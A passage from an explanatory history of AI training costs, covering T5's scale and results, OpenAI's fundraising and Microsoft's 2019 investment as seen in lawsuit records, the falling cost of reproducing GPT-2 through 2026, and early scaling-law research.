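Raffel and colleagues built their final models by combining the best methods from their comparisons with far more training. They trained models of five sizes on about a trillion tokens each, mostly from C4 but with some labelled examples from the test tasks mixed in, and then fine-tuned each model. They reached 11 billion parameters by making the feed-forward part of each layer much wider, while keeping 24 layers in both the encoder and the decoder, because TPUs work best on large matrices. They trained the models on sections of Google's TPU v3 pods, using software that combined data and model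 parallelism.

| Model | GLUE | SQuAD (exact answers, %) | SuperGLUE | English to German (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous best | 89.4 | 90.1 | 84.6 | 33.8 |
| 60 million parameters | 77.4 | 79.1 | 63.3 | 26.7 |
| 220 million | 82.7 | 85.4 | 76.2 | 30.9 |
| 770 million | 86.4 | 86.7 | 82.3 | 32.0 |
| 2.8 billion | 88.5 | 88.5 | 86.4 | 31.8 |
| 11 billion | 90.3 | 91.3 | 88.9 | 32.1 |

The largest T5 model set records on 18 of 24 measures. Its most striking result was on SuperGLUE, whose designers had chosen tasks that were easy for educated people and too hard for existing systems. T5 scored less than a point below the human score of 89.8. These scores are averages, and the gap between T5 and people varied widely by task. T5 easily beat people on two reading tests, which Raffel and colleagues took as a sign that the scoring might favour machines. On two tests of common-sense reasoning,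 where people score 100%, it reached about 94% and 95%.

T5 set no records in translation, and increasing its size beyond 770 million parameters hardly improved its translations into German. It scored 28.1 on translation into Romanian, far below the record of 38.5. More parameters could not make up for pre-training on C4, which contains only English, or for lacking the extra training examples that the best translation systems generated.

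To separate the effect of better methods from the effect of scale, Raffel and colleagues trained the standard 220-million-parameter model on a trillion tokens without the improved methods. Its GLUE score rose from 83.3 to 84.8, and adding the methods raised it to 86.0. On SuperGLUE, the extra training added 2.5 points and the methods 1.7. Thirty times as much training helped the small model only slightly more than the better methods did. Enlarging the model from 220 million to 11 billion parameters added far more, 12.7 points on SuperGLUE.

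The 6ND rule needs adjusting for T5 because each token passes through only about half of the parameters, with the encoder processing the input and the decoder the output. With that correction, training the largest model took about 400 petaflop/s-days, more than four times as much as Megatron-LM and about 400 times as much as GPT sixteen months earlier. The run would have taken nearly ten days on a full TPU v3 pod at 33% utilisation. At Google's 2019 list price of $8 an hour for each four-chip device, it would have cost about $470,000.

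## How OpenAI raised money for computing, 2016 to 2019

T5, the most expensive training run described so far, would have cost about $470,000 at Google's list prices. Two years before Google published T5, OpenAI's founders were telling one another that they would need billions of dollars. They first got discounted computing from cloud companies, then set up a company that could take investors' money. In July 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in that company.

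Much of the evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left in 2018. His lawyers filed internal emails and messages as exhibits. In early 2026, the technology news site GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents, many of them from the case, for a history of OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. It cautioned that the exhibits are a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. OpenAI has published emails that support its own account. The two sides argue mostly about motives and seldom about sums of money, so the sums are more reliable.

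### Discounted computing from Amazon and Microsoft

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which could accept donations but had no shares to sell. Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce a $1 billion commitment "to avoid sounding hopeless", and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. Journalists took the announcement at face value, and *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) still described a $1 billion endowment. Donations never came close to $1 billion. OpenAI (2024) said in a March post that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

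Cloud companies could give computing instead of money. Amazon was among the donors that OpenAI named when it launched in December 2015, and within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, asked his staff whether anyone had invited Microsoft. According to a Microsoft slide deck from August 2016, which GeekWire quotes, Amazon's contract gave OpenAI $50 million of computing for $10 million. The contract was due for renewal that September. In late August Altman told Musk that he had negotiated a $50 million "compute donation" from Microsoft over three years. He complained that Amazon had been difficult about terms, especially the marketing it expected in return. In November OpenAI and Microsoft announced that Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, would be OpenAI's main platform.

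Fifty million dollars would rent about 1,300 P100 GPUs continuously for three years at $1.46 an hour each, the price Strubell and colleagues later gave. Training GPT took eight GPUs for a month.

Microsoft mainly wanted publicity. In its slide deck, it predicted a "halo effect" for the launch of GPU servers on Azure, and access to the developers and start-ups who followed OpenAI's work. A cloud company can afford to give away computing more easily than the same amount in cash, because the gift costs it only the running of the machines and whatever another customer would have paid for them. This advantage disappears when the recipient wants more machines than the company has to spare, as OpenAI did within a year.

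### 5,000 GPUs for $12 million

OpenAI's most demanding project in 2017 was a program to play Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. It learned by playing against itself, so it needed no collected data, but even a simplified one-against-one version used more than a thousand processor cores in every experiment.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, emailed Musk in June 2017 that engineers had recently learned to combine hundreds of GPUs in one experiment, so a laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete (OpenAI, 2024, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*). He wanted ten times as many GPUs within two months. Musk replied that they should find the least expensive way to make sure computing was not a constraint.

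On 12 July Sutskever said OpenAI should go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. He put the cost at no more than $12 million in capital, plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year. If the $12 million was for the 4,400 additional GPUs, each would have cost about $2,700. Renting 4,400 P100s for a year at $1.46 an hour would have cost $56 million, more than three times as much as buying and running the new cluster. The comparison is rough because Sutskever did not say which chip he had in mind.

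Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had about 100,000 GPUs and that Facebook's had 15,000 to 20,000. At $2,700 a chip, matching Google Brain would have cost about $270 million, twice what OpenAI's nonprofit says it has received in donations. But his counts of rivals' GPUs were guesses, made in an email that argued for more money.

The same email set out a much larger plan. OpenAI was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it later described as a system that could master more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert. Sutskever expected spending on hardware to rise exponentially, but thought OpenAI could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. He also expected deep learning hardware to become ten times faster each year for four or five years. Google's TPU pods did improve that much between 2017 and 2018,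 but more of the gain came from adding chips, which a laboratory would have to pay for, than from making each chip faster.

Language models played little part in these plans. OpenAI trained GPT, which it published the following June, on eight GPUs, just over 1% of the 600 it had when Sutskever wrote.

### Microsoft refuses the Dota project

Musk had already taken a bigger request to Microsoft. In June 2017 he called Nadella and asked for 10,000 servers with Nvidia's latest GPUs, so that OpenAI could train a program to beat the best Dota players. He thought after the call that Microsoft would probably agree. Altman followed with a formal proposal in August.

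Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, told Nadella that the cost "frankly makes it a non-starter". The figures are blacked out in the public copy of his email, so the size of the expected loss is unknown. Zander saw advantages in the attention Musk and Altman would bring to Azure and in an order large enough to force Microsoft to build and buy equipment on a larger scale, but he refused to "take a complete bath" to get them.

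OpenAI signed a contract with Google instead. In December 2018 Altman wrote to Musk about a deal to move computing "from Google to Microsoft", alongside OpenAI's own data centres, so much of OpenAI's computing must have been at Google by then. The Google contract probably explains why OpenAI trained GPT-2 on TPUs.

Relations with Microsoft got worse in January 2018, when OpenAI wanted a larger deal and Brett Tanzer, a Microsoft executive, struggled to find a sponsor for it within the company. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who led AI research, had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no sign of an imminent breakthrough towards AGI. Eric Horvitz, who later became Microsoft's chief scientist, had proposed working together on AI that extends human abilities and had met little interest.

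Scott's main argument for helping OpenAI was that it was quickly gaining credibility among researchers and might otherwise go back to Amazon and disparage Azure. He was not sure that avoiding this was worth the price. None of the emails GeekWire quotes from this debate mentions language models, and GPT was still five months from publication.

### Musk leaves and asks for billions

By then Musk had stopped funding OpenAI. According to OpenAI's timeline, he and the other founders agreed in the summer of 2017 that the laboratory needed a for-profit company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and to be chief executive, and in September his wealth manager registered a company for the purpose. Sutskever and Brockman objected that Musk could end up with "unilateral absolute control" over AGI. Musk broke off the talks the same day and said he would give no more money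 until they committed to staying. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, paid for salaries and operations in the meantime.

Brockman kept a private journal, and OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints parts of it. In November 2017 he wrote that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018, and that more money would not speed it up then. The founders' long-term target was $10 billion. By Brockman's account, Musk told them that donors would "run to the hills" at that figure. The founders considered raising the money by selling a new digital currency to the public, but dropped the idea in January 2018.

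Musk preferred to make OpenAI part of Tesla, his car company. OpenAI's leaders recall that this would have given it a billion-dollar budget from the start, but its staff did not want to work at Tesla. On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman answered with a plan for custom chips, a massive data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020. Musk left the board in February. Kahn reported that OpenAI publicly attributed his departure to a conflict of interest created by Tesla's growing work on AI.

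On 17 December 2018 Altman wrote to Musk that OpenAI was making fast progress on language and hoped to generate short stories in 2019. He thought it had enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. On 26 December Musk wrote to Sutskever and Brockman, copying Altman, that OpenAI had no chance of being relevant beside Google and DeepMind without a dramatic change in its execution and resources. He said several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

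Altman was describing what OpenAI had planned to do, while Musk was describing what he thought competing with Google would take. Events over the next seven weeks did not clearly support either account. OpenAI announced GPT-2, the most capable text generator published up to then, whose final training run had cost about $43,000 at cloud prices.

### A company with a ceiling on profits

On 11 March 2019, in *OpenAI LP*, OpenAI (2019) announced a new company that could sell stakes to investors, because it said it would need to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, supercomputers and staff over the coming years. A stake in the company would also help it recruit. Brockman had told Musk a year earlier that OpenAI lost people to competitors almost entirely over pay.

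OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, a company in which limited partners put in money or work and share the profits, while a general partner is in charge. Investors and employees were the limited partners, and the nonprofit was the general partner.

OpenAI called the company "capped-profit", because each limited partner agreed in advance to a maximum return. Anything above the maximum went to the nonprofit:

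payment to an investor ≤ cap × amount invested

The first investors, who included Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's charitable foundation, could receive at most 100 times what they invested. Someone who invested $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have earned $3 billion, the remaining $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors, because they would be taking less risk.

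To protect the nonprofit's control, OpenAI allowed only a minority of its board to hold stakes in the company. Members with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as whether to pay out profits. The employment and investment contracts also stated that the mission came first, even if people lost some or all of their stake.

### How the billion-dollar deal worked

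Microsoft's investment followed on 22 July 2019. OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider and that the two companies would develop new supercomputing technology for Azure. This work led to the supercomputer of 2020. OpenAI also said it would license some of its technology to pay for computing, because building its own products would distract it from research. In the joint press release (Microsoft, 2019), the companies called Microsoft the "preferred partner" for bringing this technology to market. The licence covered only technology short of AGI, and Brockman told Kahn that OpenAI could choose what to license.

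As Kahn pointed out at the time, the exclusive contract meant Microsoft would get some of its money back as payment for computing. To use invented figures, if OpenAI spent $600 million of the $1 billion on Azure, and supplying this cost Microsoft $400 million, Microsoft would have paid $1.4 billion and received $600 million, for a net cost of $800 million. It would still own the stake it bought for $1 billion, and it could report $600 million of cloud sales. An investor without a cloud business would have paid the full $1 billion for the same stake.

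Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote in an email of 14 July 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, Azure revenue would bring Microsoft far more than the capped return. She also doubted that the cap constrained anyone much or was particularly altruistic, because she considered it "larger than 90% of public companies".

Neither company disclosed Microsoft's cap. Microsoft was not among the first investors, so the well-known cap of 100 times the investment did not apply to it. According to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that they were in "single digits now". Evidence from the trial fits this. GeekWire reported that Nadella confirmed a January 2023 memo projecting a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion Microsoft had committed by then, or about seven times the investment. According to a footnote in the memo,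 the amount would grow by 20% a year from 2025, doubling in about four years.

Microsoft also gained a veto over major changes at OpenAI. According to an internal OpenAI memo of June 2019, "Major Decisions" needed the approval of limited partners who had contributed more than half of the capital. These decisions included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, mergers and dissolution. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the capital. If that share counts its whole $1 billion investment, the other limited partners together had contributed about $176 million.

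The 85% is consistent with Brockman's statement to Kahn that Microsoft owned "a significant but not majority" stake. It is a share of the money that partners had put in, and other people, such as employees, owned parts of the company without having paid cash for them. Microsoft did not use its right to a seat on the nonprofit's board. Its approval right mattered most in 2025, when OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to replace the capped-profit structure. The new structure removed the caps on Microsoft's returns.

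### Why Microsoft changed its mind

Eighteen months earlier, Microsoft's executives had hardly wanted OpenAI as a customer. Scott had since changed his mind, and in June 2019 he emailed Nadella and Bill Gates to warn them how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google in training large models. Nadella forwarded the email to Hood, adding that it was also why Microsoft would "ensure our infra folks execute", referring to its computing infrastructure engineers. Zander had made a similar point in 2017, when he called the scale of OpenAI's demands "a good forcing function", meaning that supplying OpenAI would oblige Microsoft to build the large systems it lacked.

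Nadella said in his deposition that he and Scott had driven the decision because they found OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models more promising than the alternatives. He was speaking years later, after those models had succeeded, but Scott's email from the time is largely about language models and supports Nadella's account. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Scott testified at the trial in May 2026 that Microsoft had wanted to learn about AI while Google pulled ahead with new chips, and that it invested without expecting a profit. The claim about profit can be true only of the stake itself, since Hood expected to earn money from Azure.

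Altman was already working on the move from Google to Microsoft in December 2018, two months before OpenAI announced GPT-2 and six months before Scott's email. Neither GPT-2 nor the email can have started the talks, though they may have helped turn a computing contract into an investment.

OpenAI also offered Microsoft much more in 2019 than in 2017. In 2017 it had asked Microsoft to supply computing at a loss in return for publicity. Under the 2019 deal, Microsoft got a stake, a licence, exclusive cloud sales and a veto over major decisions. The nonprofit could not have sold Microsoft a stake before creating OpenAI LP. Microsoft's executives may therefore have changed their opinion of OpenAI's research less than the two sets of emails suggest.

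Gates disagreed with the decision. Nadella testified that Gates was clear about "wanting us to just do our own", so that Microsoft would build up its own abilities instead of relying so heavily on another organisation. Nadella's own testimony shows that Gates had a point. He called the investment a "one-way door". Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for OpenAI and one for itself, so it had to take scarce computing away from its own AI teams. It was also handing over much of its core development and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", so Nadella had insisted on access to the technology that came out of the partnership.

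By contrast, Gates's plan would have relied on teams that Scott considered too small and on the infrastructure where copying BERT had taken six months.

### Two readings of the same records

Musk's lawyers argued that Altman and Brockman had taken over a charity that Musk funded, that they had secretly planned a business that would make them rich, and that Microsoft had helped them betray the founding mission. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had supported a for-profit company in 2017, left when the others refused to let him control it, and sued only after he had started a competitor, xAI.

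Brockman's journal reads differently depending on which extracts are quoted. Musk's filing quoted a November 2017 line saying that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI published more of the entry and explained that Brockman was deciding whether to accept Musk's demand that he commit himself to the nonprofit, which Brockman never did. But the longer version also reflects badly on OpenAI. Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that Musk could correctly say they had not been honest with him.

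OpenAI published its selection of emails partly to show that it had needed billions and that Musk knew it. The emails support this as a forecast, but they are weaker evidence of an urgent shortage, because in late 2017 Brockman saw no use for extra money, and at the end of 2018 Altman thought OpenAI had enough for two years.

On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted its advisory verdict, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported that Musk promised to appeal. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), he was still waiting in mid-August for the final judgment he needed to appeal, while mediation and his antitrust claims over Microsoft's exclusive licence and exclusive supply of computing continued.

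### What a billion dollars could buy in 2019

The table compares the sums in these records with the $43,000 estimate for GPT-2's final training run.

| Item | Sum | Equivalent in GPT-2 final runs |
|---|---|---|
| T5's largest model, final run, 2019 | $470,000 | 11 |
| Sutskever's pay, 2016 | $1.9 million | 44 |
| Capital for 5,000 GPUs, July 2017 | up to $12 million | 280 |
| Amazon's computing contract, at full value | $50 million | 1,200 |
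| Donations to the nonprofit, in total | about $135 million | 3,100 |
| OpenAI's needs for 2018, in Brockman's journal | up to $150 million | 3,500 |
| Microsoft's investment, July 2019 | $1 billion | 23,000 |
| OpenAI's long-term target, late 2017 | $10 billion | 230,000 |

GPT-2's final training run cost about 0.004% of the $1 billion that Microsoft invested in OpenAI five months later. Even T5 would have cost only about 0.05% of that sum. OpenAI did not need $1 billion to train the language models of 2019, so it was raising money for models that nobody had yet built.

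However, the cost of one run leaves out most of what a laboratory spends. OpenAI LP had about 100 employees in March 2019, and Kahn reported that leading machine-learning researchers earned from several hundred thousand dollars to more than a million a year. Assuming an average cost of $300,000 per employee, the payroll came to $30 million a year, or the cost of about 700 GPT-2 runs. Kahn also cites an estimate that computing for Dota alone cost millions of dollars, and another team was teaching a robot hand to manipulate objects. GPT-2's total cost also included smaller models, trial runs and failures. If these made it a hundred times as expensive as its final run, the highest guess in the Hacker News discussion, GPT-2 still cost only $4.3 million, or 0.4% of Microsoft's investment.

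Microsoft's $1 billion investment looks less extravagant next to the trend OpenAI had published, in which training compute doubled every 3.4 months. Going from $43,000 to $1 billion takes between 14 and 15 doublings, or about four years at that pace. If the price of computing had stayed the same and OpenAI's language models had followed the trend from GPT-2 onwards, a single training run would have cost $1 billion by the spring of 2023.

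## Reproducing GPT-2: what the same model has cost since 2019

GPT-2's final training run cost about $43,000 at 2019 cloud prices, if the second-hand account of its hardware is right. In January 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model with a slightly better average test score than GPT-2 for about $73. Outsiders began copying GPT-2 within months of its announcement, because OpenAI had described the largest version without releasing it.

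### Copying a model that OpenAI had held back

OpenAI published the smallest GPT-2 in February 2019, the second in May, the third in August and the full model in November. It wanted time to study how people might misuse the larger versions, but the delay could help only while nobody else published an equivalent. The GPT-2 paper gave the model's design and the rule for choosing web pages. OpenAI withheld the training code and text, and did not disclose how many passes over the text the training took. In August OpenAI reported that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had published a full-size version, and some were holding back large models of their own. They included the designers of Grover, a news-writing model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI.

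Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, did most of the work on his copy of GPT-2 in April and May. He had never used a TPU or a transformer before. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimated that he had worked for about 200 hours and spent €600 to €800 on collecting the text and testing his program. Google lent him 512 cores of a TPU v3 pod for around a week. These made up 64 four-chip devices, probably twice as many as OpenAI had used, and at $8 an hour each, a week's use would have cost $86,000. Leahy got them through a Google programme for researchers, mostly by mentioning to its staff that he had run short of computing power.

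Leahy's program crashed when he tried to link several single TPUs. According to Google's documentation, a certain function accepted a list of TPUs. After hours of looking for his own mistake, he read the function's code and found that nobody had written that part. Training the full GPT-2 also takes about 24 GB of memory, and each core of a TPU v3 has only 16 GB. Leahy therefore replaced Adam with Adafactor, which stores averages for the rows and columns of each matrix instead of for every parameter.

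Leahy's model had as many parameters as OpenAI's but was much weaker, and probably no better than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could download. He had planned to publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but he kept it back. Several differences from OpenAI's method could explain the poor result. Leahy had to guess the learning-rate schedule and the way OpenAI joined separate pages into sequences. He also collected newer links, and 70% of the time he fed the model only texts of at least 512 tokens. The Adafactor optimiser is a less likely cause, because it had worked for Grover, a model of the same size.

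In August, *OpenGPT-2*, by Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues, described a better copy, a full-size model that anyone could download. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling. The team took Grover's training program, changed its objective to match GPT-2's and left its settings almost untouched. They valued the computing, which Google again provided, at about $50,000, and noted that slower methods would have cost less.

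Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen built their dataset, OpenWebText, by collecting and filtering pages linked from Reddit, much as OpenAI had done for WebText. They compared the five-word runs in each document and dropped documents that were too similar to others. They also dropped documents under 128 tokens, though samples that OpenAI later released showed that WebText contained pages as short as 40 tokens. OpenAI never gave them the details they asked for, but their model's perplexities were similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. Facebook trained RoBERTa partly on OpenWebText.

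Leahy guessed his settings and got a weak model, while Gokaslan and Cohen reused settings that had already worked at 1.5 billion parameters. Two attempts prove little, but they suggest that tested code helped a newcomer more than a published description did. Money was less of an obstacle than the list prices imply, but only because Google lent the machines. Leahy's experience also makes it more plausible that infrastructure delayed Microsoft's work on BERT by six months, because he spent two months of hard work on a model that fell short even though Google usually lent him the machines he asked for.

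### From $672 to $73

By 2024 a single rented server was enough to reproduce GPT-2. Karpathy wrote llm.c, a program for training GPT-2, in C and CUDA, the programming language of Nvidia's GPUs. In May he reproduced the smallest version of GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20, as Willison noted. In July he trained a model of GPT-2's full size and design in 24 hours on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The server cost $28 an hour, according to *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* (Tom's Hardware, 2024).

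Karpathy also tried training the same design for much longer. According to his model card, *gpt2 1558M final4 hf*, he planned 400,000 updates of about a million tokens each, but training became unstable at around 330,000. His computing allowance was about to run out, so he restarted from the copy saved at 300,000 and steadily lowered the learning rate to finish at 330,000. At the price per token of the $672 run, 330,000 updates would have cost roughly $7,000.

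Karpathy's next project, nanochat, trains a small chatbot from start to finish. Willison (2025) reported in *nanochat* that October that about 12 hours on eight H100s produced a model slightly better than GPT-2. Karpathy's repository, *nanochat* (2025), lists record times for reaching GPT-2's level, and the first, from 29 January 2026, is 3.04 hours.

| Date | Run | Hardware | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
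| 2019 | GPT-2 | 32 TPU v3 devices | 168 | $43,000 |
| July 2024 | llm.c | 8 H100s | 24 | $672 |
| October 2025 | nanochat | 8 H100s | about 12 | $290 |
| 29 January 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100s | 3.04 | $73 |
| 4 March 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100s | 2.02 | $48 |
| 14 March 2026 (second-hand) | nanochat | 8 H100s | 1.65 | $40 |

The sources for the last record are weaker. RepoPilot, which produces machine-written summaries of code repositories, gives the time and date. *Train your own ChatGPT*, a guide from the software vendor Apidog, gives the same time. The gains came from autoresearch, Karpathy's system for having an AI agent run experiments on the training code.

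Karpathy calls the fall from $43,000 to $73 a 600-fold reduction over seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. The arithmetic is right, but the starting price is uncertain. If OpenAI had used 32 chips instead of 32 devices, its run would have cost $10,752 and the fall would be 147-fold, or twofold a year. Machines that the provider can take back rent for less. On those, GPT-2 would have cost $12,900 and the two-hour run of March 2026 about $15, which is nearly the same ratio as at full price.

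### What counts as equal to GPT-2

In 2024 Karpathy compared his model with GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test that asks for the most plausible of four continuations of a short passage. For nanochat he used CORE, an average over 22 tests that include HellaSwag, LAMBADA and a set of school science questions. CORE first adjusts each test for guessing:

adjusted score = (accuracy − accuracy from guessing) / (1 − accuracy from guessing)

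A model that gets 44% on a test with four options scores (0.44 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.25. GPT-2's average is 0.2565, roughly a quarter of the way from random guessing to a perfect score. The January model scored 0.2585 and the two-hour model 0.2571. These margins are tiny, and the project's documentation, in a copy hosted by Mintlify, warns that CORE can be noisy, so luck may have contributed a little to some of the records.

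An average can also hide large differences, because good results on one test can offset poor results on another. CORE does not measure how well a model writes a page of text, which is what made GPT-2 famous, or how well it predicts the varied web pages in WebText. Karpathy trained both his 2024 model and his January 2026 model on FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages that a program selected for their educational value. Such pages probably prepare a model better for exam-style questions than the pages Reddit users liked in 2017. Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026) raises the same concern about HellaSwag.

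The January model is about half the size of GPT-2, so it is not a copy. Its documentation gives a training compute of 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and a setting of 12 tokens of text per parameter. By the 6ND rule, that implies about 780 million parameters and 9 billion tokens.

### Cheaper computing or less of it

The cost of a run depends on how many operations it needs, how cheap the chips' peak speed is and how much of that speed the run achieves:

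cost = operations / (utilisation × peak operations per dollar)

Splitting the fall into these factors takes several assumptions:

- OpenAI rented 32 TPU v3 devices at $8 an hour, each with a peak of 420 trillion operations a second.
- An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and cost $3.50 an hour in 2024 and $3 in 2026.
- GPT-2 processed 131 billion tokens, the number it would have reached with 250,000 updates.
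- The $672 run processed about 30 billion tokens.

| Source of the fall | 2019 to July 2024 | July 2024 to January 2026 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper peak speed | 5.4 × | 1.2 × | 6.3 × |
| Higher utilisation | 2.8 × | 1.2 × | 3.4 × |
| Fewer operations | 4.3 × | 6.5 × | 28 × |
| Total | 64 × | 9.2 × | 590 × |

A 590-fold fall in cost is about 9.2 halvings. On these assumptions, fewer operations account for 4.8 of those halvings, cheaper chips for 2.7 and higher utilisation for 1.7. Utilisation rose from about 15% for GPT-2 to 41% for the 2024 run and 50% for nanochat.

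The number of tokens GPT-2 processed is the weakest assumption. Karpathy's figure is 100 billion, which would make the saving in operations 21-fold and the gain in utilisation 4.4-fold. If GPT-2 instead ran at OpenAI's usual 33% utilisation, its training took far more operations, which would make the saving 62-fold and the gain in utilisation 1.5-fold. The contribution of cheaper chips is the same in every case, but it assumes that rental prices reflect the cost of providing computing, although they also include the cloud company's profit.

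Gundlach divided the fall in cost from 2019 to 2024 differently. He attributed a factor of about 10 to cheaper hardware, 3 to fewer operations and 2.25 to everything else, mainly utilisation. But he used a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second for the H100, which applies only when half the numbers in a matrix are zeros that the chip can skip, unlike in ordinary training. With the correct speed, his hardware factor drops to about 5.5 and his factor for everything else roughly doubles.

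### Better text and better methods

The 2024 run gives some idea of what the text contributed, because Karpathy kept GPT-2's size and design. His run used 4.3 times fewer operations than GPT-2's training, and made a single pass over FineWeb-Edu where OpenAI had made perhaps 14 passes over WebText. Better text accounts for only part of this reduction. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-2 for longer than it needed to, or lost efficiency by repeating the same text. Gundlach suspects that the way developers use text has mattered more than the text itself.

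Karpathy used the same kind of text between 2024 and January 2026, so the further 6.5-fold saving must come mainly from better methods and from a smaller model trained on less text. This figure is less certain because the test changed from HellaSwag to CORE. In March he and a contributor switched to Nvidia's ClimbMix collection, and the time fell 27%, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours.

Karpathy took many of nanochat's methods from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 as fast as possible on eight H100s. Contestants must reach a fixed loss on fixed text, so better data cannot help them. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Gundlach estimates that nearly all of the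 speedup came from doing fewer operations, and that changes to the architecture contributed most.

One of the best-known inventions was Muon, an optimiser that adjusts each matrix of parameters as a whole so that a few strong directions do not dominate the update. Laboratories have since used it for much larger models, including Kimi K2. Most of the gains came from modest changes, such as adopting a new software library or adjusting a setting. METR classified every record and found that these changes accounted for about a 21-fold improvement. One contestant got a 30% speedup largely by switching to a new attention routine in PyTorch.

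Nanochat gained less than the speedrun, partly because Karpathy accepts only changes that work for models of every size. Some speedrun tricks help only at the size the contestants train. Estimates of progress on larger models also tend to be higher. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023. The central estimate here for GPT-2's level of performance is a halving about every 17 months, slower but within their range of 2 to 22 months.

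### The research that $73 leaves out

The $73 pays for one successful run by someone who already knows what works. METR (2026) later estimated very roughly that each 1% improvement in the speedrun costs $2,500 in human labour. If nanochat were as hard to improve, making it 10% faster would cost about $25,000 in labour and save $7 a run.

Automating the search still costs money. In May 2026 the company Prime Intellect had AI agents look for better optimisers for the speedrun model. They set records after about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 GPUs. At $3 an hour, that GPU time would cost $42,000, almost exactly what GPT-2's final run cost. The agents were good at adjusting settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed records set by people to keep improving.

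Training the best models became more expensive over the same period. When Tom's Hardware reported the $672 run in 2024, it put the cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the year before, at $100 million. By these figures, the cost of matching GPT-2 had fallen 64-fold in five years, but GPT-4 had cost more than 2,000 times as much to train as GPT-2 did in 2019.

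## Scaling laws and GPT-3: predicting the return on a larger model

By the end of 2019 there was good evidence that larger language models predicted text better, but anyone planning a model ten times larger still had to guess how much better it would be. Researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu had begun to measure these gains before GPT existed, and in January 2020 OpenAI published formulas for predicting them.

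### Regular curves before GPT

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, December 2017) appeared six months before GPT and measured how the error of neural networks falls as the training data grows. The experiments covered translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, used about 50 years of GPU time, and included no transformers.

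For each task they took a large dataset and trained networks on 0.1% of it, then 0.2%, 0.4% and so on. At each step they searched for the network size that worked best. In all four fields the error followed a power law:

error = a × m^(−b)

Here m is the amount of data, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Under a power law, every doubling of the data lowers the error by the same percentage. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results lie on a straight line, and b determines how steeply it falls.

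For models that predict words, b was about 0.066. Ten times as much text therefore lowers the loss by 14%, and halving the loss takes about 36,000 times as much. Existing theory predicted a much steeper line, with b at 0.5 or 1, and Hestness and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also expected the loss to stop falling at some point, because some errors are unavoidable however much data a network is trained on.

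Changing the network's design moved the line up or down but hardly changed its slope. LSTMs with two and four layers, and a recurrent network with a quite different structure, all improved at almost the same rate. If this holds generally, a design that is 5% better on a small dataset should be about 5% better on a large one, so researchers can test ideas on small datasets, which takes less computing. Hestness and colleagues wrote that better designs often depend on "unreliable epiphany", and recommended more data and computing as a lower-risk way to make progress.

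### OpenAI's formulas

Kaplan and colleagues did the same for transformers, and measured the effects of model size and training compute as well as data. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, without counting embeddings, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. The text was WebText2, which added Reddit links from January to October 2018 to OpenAI's earlier collection and contained 20.3 million documents. They fitted three formulas for the loss L:

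L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

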